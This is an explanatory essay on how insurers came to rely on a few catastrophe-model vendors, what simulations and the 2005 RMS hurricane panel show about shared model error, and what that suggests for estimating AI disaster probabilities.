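# What insurers' reliance on a few catastrophe models teaches about estimating AI disaster risk

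## How catastrophe models work and how AI disaster probabilities are estimated

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible hurricanes, earthquakes or other disasters and estimates how often losses of each size will occur. Insurers widely adopted these models in the 1990s. Most license them from a very small number of vendors, as do reinsurers, which insure insurers against their largest losses. When a vendor revises a model, prices and capital requirements can shift across a whole market even if the weather has not changed.

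More recently, researchers and forecasters have begun publishing estimates of the chance that AI will kill very large numbers of people, destroy great wealth or escape human control, and others repeat those figures in policy debates. In both fields, most people who use a probability of disaster took it from the same few sources, which raises the question of what they should do with it. If fifty insurers report the same hurricane risk because they all ran the same software, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one insurer's report. The same is true of fifty policy papers that quote one survey. Insurers have dealt with this problem for some thirty years, so their record is worth studying. It is less certain that its lessons apply to AI, because hurricanes recur and produce claims, while no AI disaster on the scale in question has happened yet.

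### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

Before catastrophe models existed, insurers used rules of thumb. One, according to The Actuary's *Insights*, was to double the largest historical loss. The past is a poor guide to rare disasters because the record is short and builders, building codes and property values have changed since the last big disaster.

A catastrophe model replaces the short historical record with a long simulated one. In August 2025, US state insurance regulators adopted an introduction to the method through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). It is attached to the minutes of NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025). The calculation has four parts.

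A catastrophe model begins with a catalogue of simulated events. Each event has a size, a location or path, and a yearly probability, which modellers derive from weather history, geology and geography. The catalogue behind *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) from Verisk, one of the main vendors, covers 100,000 simulated years. Each simulated year is one version of what could happen next year.

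The model then calculates the wind speed or water depth at each insured address for every simulated storm, allowing for terrain.

A damage function converts the intensity of a hazard, such as the peak gust at a house, into a mean damage ratio, the average share of the building's value destroyed at that intensity. The same wind can damage neighbouring houses very differently, so models put a probability distribution around that mean, as Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* explains. The damage function also depends on what the insurer knows about the building, such as its construction, age and roof. Where the insurer's records have gaps, the model uses default assumptions, which makes the result less certain.

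Last, the model applies the terms of the policy to get the insured loss. For example, if a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and a gust has a mean damage ratio of 15%, the expected damage is $60,000. A $10,000 deductible leaves the insurer about $50,000 to pay. A real model applies the deductible across the whole distribution of damage, which gives a somewhat higher payment. The model adds up the losses for all houses and events to produce a table of simulated years and their losses.

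Vendors make choices at each of these steps, and the NAIC warns that different models can give significantly different results for the same buildings.

### A small exceedance curve

Suppose an insurer's catalogue has 1,000 simulated years. Nothing happens in 900 of them, and exactly one of five possible events occurs in each of the other 100. All numbers here are invented.

| Event | Years in which it occurs | Insured loss | Years with a loss at least this large | Yearly probability | Return period |
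|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hurricane, city | 5 | $500m | 5 | 0.5% | 200 years |
| Severe hurricane, countryside | 5 | $300m | 10 | 1% | 100 years |
| Moderate hurricane | 10 | $150m | 20 | 2% | 50 years |
| Weak hurricane | 30 | $60m | 50 | 5% | 20 years |
| Tropical storm | 50 | $20m | 100 | 10% | 10 years |

The loss and probability columns together make up the exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance of a loss of each size or larger. The return period is one divided by that chance, so this insurer's 100-year loss is $300 million. The term "100-year loss" misleads many people because such losses don't occur at regular intervals. The chance of at least one in any 30 years is about 26%.

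The average annual loss is the sum of all the losses in the catalogue divided by the number of years:

(5 × 500 + 5 × 300 + 10 × 150 + 30 × 60 + 50 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = $8.3 million

The insurer must collect that amount each year to break even on catastrophes in the long run, before expenses and profit, although no single year will have a loss of $8.3 million. Real catalogues also contain years with several disasters, so modellers draw one curve for the largest single event of the year and another for the year's total, though the two curves are the same in this example.

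If the vendor then releases a new version in which the severe city hurricane strikes in ten years out of 1,000 instead of five, the average annual loss rises by 30%, to $10.8 million, and the 100-year loss rises by 67%, from $300 million to $500 million. Historical records can hardly settle which version is right. The chance of seeing no such storm in 150 years is 47% under the old rate and 22% under the new one, so even a record that long with no such storm would favour the old version by only about two to one.

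Real curves have the same shape. For insured losses worldwide in 2026, Verisk gives an average annual loss of $171 billion, a 100-year loss of $477 billion and a 250-year loss of $606 billion. The 250-year figure is based on the worst 400 of the 100,000 simulated years. Five years earlier, Verisk put the average annual loss at $87 billion. Part of the increase came from growth in the amount and price of property, and part came from Verisk adding regions and perils and revising its models.

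### Who uses the output

Insurers build the average annual loss into their premiums, and use losses at chosen return periods to decide how much reinsurance to buy. Reinsurers run models to choose and price the risks they take on. Some of the risk goes to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose holders lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Artemis, a news service for that market, describes fund managers hiring modelling and underwriting staff to work alongside the risk models, partly because they worry about systemic risk.

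Rating agencies use modelled losses to judge whether an insurer could survive a bad year. Regulators consider them when an insurer asks to change its rates and when setting the capital it must hold. According to NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), an earlier draft of the regulators' introduction, the US capital charge includes 100-year losses from a list of vendors' hurricane and earthquake models. The draft also lists as a concern that a new version of a model can change its results dramatically.

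If everyone in the invented example used that one model, the 67% jump would affect them all at once. The insurer would want more reinsurance on the day the reinsurer raised its price, and the rating agency and the regulator would both ask for more capital. None of them would have an independent figure to check the new one against.

### Four ways to estimate the risk of an AI disaster

Vendors have since extended catastrophe models to disasters that people cause, including terrorism and cyberattacks, as NAIC's draft *Catastrophe Models Property* notes. Historical data is less useful for these disasters, and for terrorism, the draft says, experts must rely on judgement. AI disasters are even harder to model from past events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points to the lack of historical data and to how little even developers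 understand the systems they train. People have tried to fill this gap with four kinds of estimate.

Some estimates of the probability of an AI disaster come from surveys and forecasting tournaments. Survey respondents usually give their probability once, while tournament forecasters exchange arguments and revise their estimates. Tournament organizers may also score forecasters on questions that resolve soon.

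Other researchers divide the events leading to disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Modest disagreements about each step lead to large differences in the final estimate. Six steps at 80% each give a 26% probability of disaster, while six at 60% give 5%.

Forecasters extrapolate AI capability by fitting a trend to past measurements of what AI systems can do and extending it to a level they consider dangerous. This gives a date for reaching that level, but converting the date into a probability of disaster takes further assumptions, which is why Touzet and colleagues insist that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and never its output.

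Scenario models of particular harms trace a single route, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, from its source to the damage, and assign a likelihood and severity to the steps. They are the approach most similar to catastrophe models, but Touzet and colleagues find that published examples seldom cover the whole route and tend to neglect how one step's probability depends on another's.

AI estimates often cover decades, while an exceedance curve covers one year. A 10% chance over 75 years, spread evenly, comes to 0.14% a year, or a return period of about 700 years. Spreading the risk evenly is a fair approximation for earthquakes on many faults but a poor one for a technology that changes every few months.

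### Which disaster?

Two people who each put "AI risk" at 5% may be talking about different events, such as extinction, mass death or loss of control. Extinction means that no humans survive. Mass death needs a numerical threshold, because it could mean a million deaths or the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 times as many. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down.

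Extinction is a form of mass death, so it cannot be more probable than mass death. Loss of control could be more or less probable than either, because it could begin without any deaths, and a terrorist could cause mass death without any loss of control by using an obedient AI system to make a pathogen. Averaging the probability of loss of control with the probability of mass death therefore gives a number that is not the probability of any outcome.

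Insured loss is narrower still, because it counts only what insurers owe under their contracts. Verisk estimates that about 38% of the world's economic losses from natural disasters are insured, but the share varies enormously. An earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025 caused about $12 billion of economic loss, of which insurers covered less than $100 million. A failure at a large cloud-computing company could produce heavy claims without killing anyone, while human extinction would produce no claims.

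### Same model, same data, same people

Computer scientists took the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a harvest if every field holds the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies it to many decision-makers who rely on one algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and Creel, 2022) also includes separate systems that share components, such as training data. For disaster probabilities, a model monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models with the same data, structure or authors.

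With the same model, the mechanism is plain: a mistake by one vendor, or in one much-cited study, reaches every user at once.

Separate teams can build separate models but fit them to the same record, such as one list of past hurricanes or one series of AI test scores. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, a group of Oxford researchers and insurance practitioners, warned in *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* that models fitted to the same history have correlated errors. In Bommasani and Creel's experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. The experiments tested algorithmic fairness, so they bear on disaster models only by analogy, but they suggest that counting models is a poor way to measure diversity.

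One small circle of experts builds the models, sits on the panels and answers the surveys, so the resulting estimates can share the same errors. Sometimes similar training is enough to produce shared errors. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party cites an experiment in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same software, in the hope that their faults would differ, but they made similar errors in the same places.

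All three kinds produce shared error, which averaging does not remove. If n forecasters are equally accurate and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasters, or even a thousand, is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones.

The danger is greatest for rare events, where the chance that a model is wrong can exceed the probability it gives. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party compares estimates of about one nuclear meltdown per million reactor-years with the record of three major accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, a rate 200 times higher. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from newer designs than the reactors that failed, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

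In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that when many firms hire with the same algorithm, the harms are smaller than critics suppose. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than many different ones would, because the runner-up at one firm can be first choice at the next. This reasoning does not apply to disasters, because a hiring error moves a job from one person to another, whereas a shared underestimate of hurricane risk can leave every insurer short of money in the same week. Two of their other points apply better. A bad outcome is easier to trace when a single algorithm lies behind it, and one algorithm that combines several can do at least as well as using them separately, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this can be achieved in practice.

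Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that decision-makers who all use the same algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each of them alone and no unexpected shock occurs. This result should trouble any insurer that simply buys the best model on the market.

The way to guard against an error depends on whether the models share it. A second vendor's model protects against a mistake that only the first model makes, but it helps much less if both vendors fitted their models to the same storm record. Similarly, a panel of ten experts who trained in the same two laboratories may provide little more independent information than two experts would.

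## Why insurers came to rely on three model vendors, and what a simulation says it costs

In the late 1990s, three American firms, none much more than ten years old, supplied almost every catastrophe model on the market. An insurer that wanted a second opinion on its hurricane risk therefore had very few choices.

### Three companies and one hurricane

Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in Boston in 1987. Risk Management Solutions (RMS) grew out of earthquake research at Stanford University a year later, and an earthquake engineering consultancy in San Francisco launched EQECAT in 1994. Few insurers took much notice of AIR or RMS at first. Their costliest hurricane so far, Hugo in 1989, had cost them about $4 billion, and rules of thumb seemed adequate.

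Hurricane Andrew crossed south Florida on August 24, 1992. Within hours AIR faxed its clients an estimate that insured losses might exceed $13 billion, which many refused to believe. The final figure was about $15.5 billion, and around ten insurers went bankrupt. Within about a year investors had put several billion dollars into new reinsurers in Bermuda. These companies had no claims history, so they relied heavily on models. Once reinsurers used models to set prices, an insurer who wanted to dispute a price needed to run one too.

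Insurers bought the whole model because part of it had worked for Andrew. AIR already knew roughly where the storm had gone and how strong its winds had been, so its faxed estimate tested only the steps that turn wind into damage and damage into claims. It did not test the catalogue of simulated storms, and no single landfall could have.

Larger companies have since bought all three vendors. Insurance Services Office, which became Verisk, bought AIR in 2002, and CoreLogic, a property data company now called Cotality, bought EQECAT in 2013. Moody's bought RMS in 2021. Moody's also rates the financial strength of insurers, including some that use its model. Outside checks on insurers also tend to rely on the same companies. When the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which supervises that country's insurers, tested how they would cope with a large earthquake, Moody's and Verisk helped develop the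 scenario, along with a state geology institute.

Clark left AIR and in 2007 started a competitor, Karen Clark & Company (KCC), which now plans to build models partly with AI. *AI reshaping cat modelling as re/insurers seek more current risk insight* (Mixides, 2026) reports that KCC is training machine-learning systems to recognise types of thunderstorm from tens of thousands of radar images labelled by meteorologists. KCC expects AI to cut the time for a model update from months to days, though it sells models and so has an interest in that estimate. Early models drew their storms from statistical distributions fitted to the historical record, whereas KCC simulates the weather with atmospheric equations. Since 2018 it has also been able to compare its estimates with actual claims.

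Hail and tornadoes produce claims every season, so errors in a thunderstorm model show up quickly. But hurricanes severe enough to bankrupt insurers are rare, so an AI-built model will have as few claims to learn from as the old models did. If models were updated faster, insurers would also have more new versions to check and less time for each.

### What Bermuda's insurers use

Bermuda is a good place to see how far competition has spread, because many of the world's reinsurers are based there and the regulator surveys their use of models. In its report on 2015, the regulator wrote that AIR, RMS and EQECAT "practically control the entire catastrophe modelling sector". *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) compiles the survey results from 2011 to 2017. The table shows the results for every second year as shares of the firms that answered.

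| Vendor models used | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS only | 33.3% | 28.6% | 39.4% | 40.5% |
| AIR only | 6.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 18.9% |
| AIR and RMS | 36.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% | 40.5% |
| EQECAT and RMS | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 21.2% | 14.3% | 6.1% | 0% |
| **One vendor, total** | 39.4% | 40.0% | 48.5% | 59.4% |

The survey is small. Its percentages are consistent with samples of 33 firms in 2011 and 37 in 2017. At those sizes, the number of firms using a single vendor rose from 13 (39.4%) to 22 (59.4%), and the number using three fell from seven to none.

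Much of that fall came from EQECAT losing its customers. About a quarter of the firms used its model in 2011, always alongside a rival's, and none did by 2017. If those firms had cancelled EQECAT and kept their other models, the share using both AIR and RMS would have risen to about 58%. It ended at about 40%, so firms were also dropping a second model or never taking one up.

Insurers also reduced their loading, the percentage they usually add to the modelled loss to cover what the model leaves out. The average loading fell from 16.3% in 2011 to 7.7% in 2015, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk in Bermuda Report 2015* (2018), which suggests that better models and data may explain the fall. If that explanation is wrong, an insurer with one model and a small loading has little protection.

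Later surveys suggest the trend has continued. In 2015, 51.6% of Bermuda's insurers used more than one model to add up their total exposure to each disaster. In 2024, only 13.3% of individual companies and 7.7% of insurance groups did, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025). The two surveys may count firms slightly differently, but the gap is very wide. The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reports from the 2024 survey that many insurers license models from two vendors. This is compatible with the low figures because an insurer can license two models and use only one to calculate its totals. AIR's model has replaced RMS's as the most used.

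The share of companies doing some modelling in-house has grown, though, from about 35% in 2011 to about 41% in 2024. However, the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2021 Report* (2022) describes insurers developing their own models for cases that the vendors' models do not cover well enough. Such models are useful, but they do not provide a second estimate for risks the vendors already cover, such as Florida hurricanes.

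### Why insurers converge

In 2015 the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party set out to explain why so many insurers rely on so few models. Amlin, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, organised the group with Oxford University. Members included people from AIR, RMS, CoreLogic, the Bank of England and the rating agency Standard & Poor's. Their white paper therefore criticises the industry largely from the inside, and it relies more on experience than on measurement.

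A vendor needs meteorologists, engineers, programmers and a great deal of claims data to build a hurricane model, but licensing it to one more customer costs almost nothing extra, so the market has room for only a few vendors. Renting a model is far cheaper for an insurer than building one, but the insurer then has less reason to employ people who could tell whether the model is any good. The working party calls this the "outsourcing of cognition".

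The same economics leave some places and perils without models, because vendors build models where their customers already do business. Bushfires have long been a danger in Australia, but Moody's planned its first high-definition model of them for September 2025, according to *Three new high definition models help tackle risk challenges*.

Regulation can make it more expensive to use several models. Insurers in Europe need a regulator's approval to set their capital using their own risk calculations, and they must justify each catastrophe model they add. Dickie Whitaker, chief executive of Oasis, told Cundy in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study* that this expense had discouraged insurers from using several models. The European insurance regulator rejected the claim. Whitaker has an interest in insurers using more models, since Oasis runs a platform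 that hosts models from many suppliers. The Bermuda survey cannot settle the dispute, because single-vendor use could have been rising for several reasons.

Executives also risk less blame if they use the same model as everyone else, because when it loses them money, many others lose money too. They would have to explain their choice if they lost money with an unusual model. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party recalls the old saying that nobody was ever fired for buying IBM. Consultants' surveys make it even easier to conform by showing model builders what rival firms assume about extreme losses.

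Price competition pushes insurers towards shared optimism about risk. A car insurer that charges too little finds out from claims within months. An insurer that charges too little to cover a 200-year hurricane may win customers for decades, and competitors that charge the right price must lower it or lose business.

The working party also worries that underwriters, the people who decide which risks to accept and at what price, are forgetting how to judge risk unaided. It compares them to airline pilots who rarely fly by hand. Older pilots can rely on skills they learned before the autopilot, but their successors never acquire them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because underwriters of rare disasters never had the constant feedback that pilots got from flying by hand. Before Andrew, underwriters judged hurricane risk badly, without much help from models. Anders Sandberg, one of the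 Oxford members, conceded much of this in Oxford Martin School's *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2015), where he observed that a successful career in predicting risk may be only luck in avoiding the rare disaster. Insurers have probably lost the habit of asking whether an estimate makes sense more than the ability to estimate a 200-year loss.

Sandberg and several of his Oxford colleagues also worked on risks from AI. He, Owain Evans and Andrew Snyder-Beattie were at the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival until it closed in 2024, and Evans later led research on misaligned language models. The white paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, on why people misjudge probabilities. The comparison between insurance models and AI risk estimates is therefore older than it may seem, and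 it comes from a smaller group of people. People who worry about AI are partly citing their own colleagues when they cite the white paper in support.

### Scoring an insurer's mix of models

The white paper includes a scorecard that an insurer can use to rate its own contribution to shared risk. Its ten factors, such as the quality of the insurer's data and the number of suppliers it can choose from, have weights that add up to 100. Model diversity has a weight of 14, and no factor has a higher one. To set the weights, the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party drew on rounds of questions to experts, an early simulation of the insurance market, and a pilot experiment on underwriters.

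The scorecard measures model diversity by normalized entropy, which is 0 when an insurer relies wholly on one model and 1 when it relies equally on all the models it uses. If an insurer uses n models and gives them shares x₁ to xₙ of its reliance, then:

normalized entropy = −(x₁ ln x₁ + … + xₙ ln xₙ) ÷ ln n

In the white paper's example, an insurer has three models, and one of them has five times as much influence as each of the others. The shares are 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7:

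(1/7 × 1.946 + 1/7 × 1.946 + 5/7 × 0.336) ÷ 1.099 ≈ 0.72

The scorecard converts 0.72 into 3 on a scale where 0 is best and 5 is worst. It then multiplies the 3 by the weight of 14 and divides by 5, which adds 8.4 points to a total of 61.6 out of 100. A higher total means more systemic risk.

The formula can lower an insurer's entropy when it adds a model. An insurer that divides its business evenly between two models has the maximum entropy of 1. If it then uses a third model for 2% of its business, its entropy drops to 0.71, slightly below that of the insurer in the example, although it has kept both models and gained a little diversity. The drop comes from dividing by ln n. Without that division, raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of models, which rises from 2.0 to about 2.2 when the insurer adds the third.

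A more serious weakness is that entropy does not account for whether models share data and therefore mistakes. The score also covers only one firm at a time, so every insurer in a market could use the same two models in the same proportions and still get the top score. The working party intended the scorecard to help firms assess themselves. It advised against using the scorecard to compare or regulate firms, because they would learn to improve the score without reducing the risk.

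### A simulated insurance market

Insurers could fail together long before they had software. In 1693 French ships attacked a convoy of about 400 English and Dutch merchant vessels, causing losses of around £1 million, and 33 London underwriters went bankrupt. Heinrich and colleagues cite this as an early case of too little diversity in judging risk, but it is at least as much a case of too many underwriters insuring the same ships. Shared exposure and shared judgement usually occur together in real markets, so we can rarely tell from past losses how much harm a shared model does on its own.

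A simulation can separate them. Heinrich and colleagues wrote a program in which many simulated firms follow simple rules and the market's behaviour emerges from their dealings with each other. The program has 20,000 insurable properties across four regions. A catastrophe hits each region about once every 33 years on average. It destroys at least a quarter of the insured value there, and larger losses are rarer. Insurers collect premiums, pay claims and dividends, buy reinsurance or issue catastrophe bonds, and go bankrupt when they cannot pay. Premiums rise when the industry's total capital falls.

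Each firm uses a single catastrophe model to estimate its 200-year loss in each of four regions, and takes on a new policy only if its capital is at least twice the largest estimate. There are four models, all wrong by design but equally accurate overall. Each understates the risk in a different region and overstates it in the other three, by a factor of two.

Heinrich and colleagues then compared markets with one, two, three and four models, dividing the firms evenly among the models. They ran each version 400 times, for 4,000 simulated months per run, with the same catastrophes at the same times in all four versions. The percentages in the table are changes from the one-model market.

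| Models in the market | Events that bankrupted over 10% of firms | Uninsured properties | Number of insurers | Insurers' spare capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | – | – | – |
| Two | 3,013 | −25% | +18% | +36% |
| Three | 1,981 | −40% | +22% | +48% |
| Four | 1,561 | −50% | +21% | +55% |

Using four models instead of one cut mass bankruptcies by 63%, from between ten and eleven per run to about four, but the total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed. When every firm used the same model, all of them were least prepared for a catastrophe in the region whose risk it underestimated, and the worst events bankrupted more than a third of the industry. With four models in use, about a quarter of firms were badly prepared for a catastrophe in any given region, and the rest had capital to spare.

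The market with one model also left about twice as many properties uninsured, roughly 6,000 compared with 3,000 in the market with four. Insurers in the simulation try to balance their risks across regions, so when they all overestimate the risk in the same three regions, they all limit the cover they offer there. With four models, every region has some insurers who consider it a bargain. Premiums in the two markets differed by less than 1%.

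An earlier version of the paper, *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019), gives the difference in uninsured properties as only about 50%. But its counts are nearly the same as the later version's, and they also show about twice as many uninsured properties. It acknowledges that the insurer MS Amlin, the successor to the white paper's sponsor, paid for the work. The simulation and the white paper came out of one research project, so they should not count as two independent findings.

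### How far to trust the result

In the simulation, no two models underrate the same region. If all four had underrated the same one, a market with four models would have behaved exactly like a market with one. Real vendors fall between these two cases, probably well short of the first, because they share so much data and training. The 63% fall is best read as what diversity could achieve if vendors made entirely different mistakes.

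All vendors share some mistakes. In 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives, and companies far away claimed for income they lost when their suppliers stopped delivering. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party recounts that catastrophe models left out such claims. Lloyd's put its own losses at £1.4 billion.

The result for uninsured properties depends even more on how the programmers chose the models' errors. Every model in the simulation overestimates the risk in three regions out of four, so insurers that share a model are too cautious in most regions. If the models had underestimated the risk everywhere, sharing one would have left fewer properties uninsured, at least until the insurers failed. The finding about bankruptcies is more robust, because any underestimate that all firms share will tend to bankrupt them together, whatever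 errors the models make elsewhere.

Heinrich and colleagues also ran the simulation with half the safety margin, so that firms held only enough capital to cover their largest estimated 200-year loss. Mass bankruptcies rose to 22,486 with one model and 10,323 with four, so diversity still cut them by more than half. But with the full margin, the market with one model had only 4,212. In this simulation, doubling the capital margin prevented more mass bankruptcies than quadrupling the number of models. Capital is expensive, and the paper doesn't compare the costs of the two remedies, but a regulator who could choose only one would have good reason to require more capital.

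With one model, reinsurance slightly reduced the number of mass bankruptcies, from 4,385 to 4,212. With four models, it raised the number from 1,229 to 1,561, because an insurer that relies on a reinsurer to pay its claims can fail when the reinsurer does. Reinsurance contracts can therefore undo some of the protection that insurers get from using different models.

Heinrich and colleagues check the simulation against the real industry by comparing the ups and downs of simulated premiums with an index of real reinsurance prices. The simulated series had to be rescaled to the same magnitude as the real one before the comparison, so their almost identical averages and spreads are not evidence that the simulation is realistic. The timing of the ups and downs is a fairer test. Real prices show a cycle of about eight years, and simulated ones show cycles of eight and eleven years. The simulation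 also produces a few large firms and many small ones, as the real industry does.

These are modest checks, and the paper calls its setting "an entirely hypothetical world".

The simulated firms also cannot combine several models, as real insurers can. Combining models can give each insurer a better estimate. But if every insurer blends the same models in the same way, they all arrive at the same figure, and wherever that figure is too low, they run short of capital together. The market is then as uniform as one with a single model, although its shared estimate may be more accurate. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party warns of a similar effect when every firm spreads its risks in the same way. The protection in the simulation came from disagreement between firms, which no firm can supply alone.

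## The 2005 expert panel that raised hurricane risk estimates

The insurers in the simulation used the same models throughout, but real vendors revise theirs. In October 2005 RMS asked four scientists how many hurricanes would strike the United States over the next five years, and it used their answers to raise the rate of severe storms in its model by about a third. Reinsurers were charging for the extra risk before RMS released the new version, but the next five years were unusually quiet.

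The two fullest accounts come from opposite sides. *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007), written by RMS employees, explains the method. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) reports what the scientists later told the Sarasota Herald-Tribune, a Florida newspaper.

### Why RMS wanted a new storm rate

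Until then, modellers had assumed that hurricanes would strike about as often as they had on average since 1900. By 2005 that rate looked too low. Since 1995 the Atlantic had averaged 4.1 major hurricanes (those with winds of at least 111 miles per hour) a year, compared with 2.7 since 1950. The 2004 and 2005 seasons cost insurers more than $80 billion, about half of it from Hurricane Katrina. Scientists disagreed about whether a natural cycle or global warming had caused the increase in hurricanes, but most expected the Atlantic to stay active for at least another ten years.

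The evidence from the coast was weaker, and insurers pay mainly for storms that reach it. Only about 10% of the Atlantic's major hurricanes between 1995 and 2003 were still major hurricanes when they struck the United States, compared with 27% since 1950. Roger Pielke, a professor of environmental studies at the University of Colorado, found in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (2009) that the number of named storms in the Atlantic explains only about 21% of the yearly variation in US landfalls. He also found that the increase in storms had come in the far east of the ocean, far from insured homes.

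RMS's customers wanted a shorter forecast anyway. According to St. John, some reinsurers wanted confirmation that global warming had raised the risk, and investors wanted to know the odds for the few years their money was at stake. RMS settled on five years, which covers most insurance contracts and catastrophe bonds. That is also about long enough to average out the effect of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that suppresses Atlantic hurricanes.

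### Four scientists in Bermuda

The panel met on a Saturday in a Bermuda hotel, after a conference on climate change that RMS had helped sponsor. Its members were Jim Elsner of Florida State University, Kerry Emanuel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tom Knutson of the US government's ocean and weather agency, and Mark Saunders of University College London.

*Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*, by Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat, argues that expert panels are especially useful when scientific theories conflict. The panel's four experts disagreed about why hurricanes had increased. But St. John writes that the field was divided, and that all four belonged to the camp that thought activity was rising and that models could predict it. RMS needed experts who disagreed about how many hurricanes to expect.

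RMS asked the panel how many hurricanes would form in the Atlantic, how many would hit the United States and how many the Caribbean, and how long the active period would last. For the Atlantic as a whole, the panel gave 90% weight to the average since 1995 and 10% to the average since 1950, which came to just under four major hurricanes a year.

For the US coast, each scientist gave the probability that the yearly number of landfalls would exceed certain levels, such as the averages since 1900 and since 1995. RMS converted these probabilities into a yearly rate for each scientist and averaged the rates. The result was 2.1 hurricanes a year, 0.9 of them major, compared with averages of 1.7 and 0.66 since 1900. RMS tried several ways of averaging, but the choice changed the result by only a few per cent.

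The size of the increase depends on the baseline. Lonfat and colleagues put the rise in major landfalls at 35%, while St. John reports a rise from 0.63 to 0.90, or 43%. The 0.63 also appears in the RMS paper, but as the result of a resampling exercise. The plain average of 0.66 is the better baseline.

RMS then checked the answer another way. If the Atlantic produces just under four major hurricanes a year and 27% of them reach the United States, about one a year will strike. That agrees with 0.9, but both numbers came from the same four people and the same storm record. The method is also unreliable. Pielke tested it on 2000 to 2008 by imagining a forecaster who knew exactly how many storms the Atlantic would produce and assumed a fixed share would reach land. That forecaster would have been more accurate than the long-run average in only five of the nine years.

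The two accounts conflict on how closely the scientists agreed. St. John writes that their estimates had little in common except that all were above average, while Lonfat and colleagues report that they differed by less than 5% for major hurricanes. Even close agreement would have been weak evidence for the panel's figure of 0.9, which is also the average for 1995 to 2005, one of the benchmarks in the questions. That average is based on only about ten storms in eleven years, many of them in the last two seasons. A count of ten random events has a standard error of about three, so the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2 a year.

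The longer record supported the forecast better. Lonfat and colleagues picked out the years when the Atlantic was in an active phase, 1926 to 1969 and 1995 to 2005, and found averages of 2.1 landfalls and 0.83 major landfalls a year. About a fifth of the five-year averages for major landfalls since 1900 were higher than the panel's forecast. So the forecast was a reasonable guess if the active phase continued and kept landfalls frequent.

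Elsner wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested that they were due to shift north towards the Carolinas. He says the facilitator told him there was no time because people had planes to catch. Lonfat and colleagues agree that time was too short, and say RMS worked out the regional pattern afterwards. RMS put the largest increases in Georgia, the Carolinas and the east coast of Florida. The panel therefore never settled how much the risk would change in each area, which matters most to individual homeowners because their premiums depend on local risk.

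RMS presented the meeting as a formal elicitation with a neutral mediator, but Elsner told St. John, "We were just winging it." He had expected a scholarly conversation and grew uneasy when he realised that RMS would put the numbers into its model. The company had deliberately not told the scientists how storm rates become financial results. There is a good reason to withhold this, since experts who know the financial effects of their estimates may skew them, but it also meant that the scientists didn't know how much care the estimates required. By 2010 two of the four no longer supported the estimates, although Knutson said he would give the same ones again.

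### From storms to losses

In March 2006 RMS announced that average annual losses would rise by 40% along the Gulf Coast and in Florida and the Southeast, and by 25% to 30% further north, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006). Projected losses rose more than the projected number of hurricanes because the largest increase was in major hurricanes, which have caused about 85% of past damage.

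Estimates of rare, very large losses rose less, by 15% to 25% for return periods of 50 to 100 years, according to Lonfat and colleagues. If every storm becomes 35% more frequent, the average annual loss rises by 35%, but the new 100-year loss is only as large as the old 135-year loss.

The same release contained new damage functions and new assumptions about how costs surge after a disaster, which RMS drew from claims in 2004 and 2005. An insurer that ran the new version therefore saw the combined effect of the panel and these other changes.

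### How the estimate spread before the model came out

RMS released the model in May 2006. About six months earlier, insurers and reinsurers had started raising their own loss estimates by 30% to 40%, using percentages from RMS's promotional material.

In December 2005 A.M. Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, adopted the five-year forecast for its stress test. To pass, an insurer had to be able to survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row, with the size of a 100-year hurricane taken from the new model. Insurers that distrusted the forecast now had to hold capital against it or risk a lower rating. St. John found from reinsurers' calls with investors that at least six were pricing contracts on the new estimate by January 2006.

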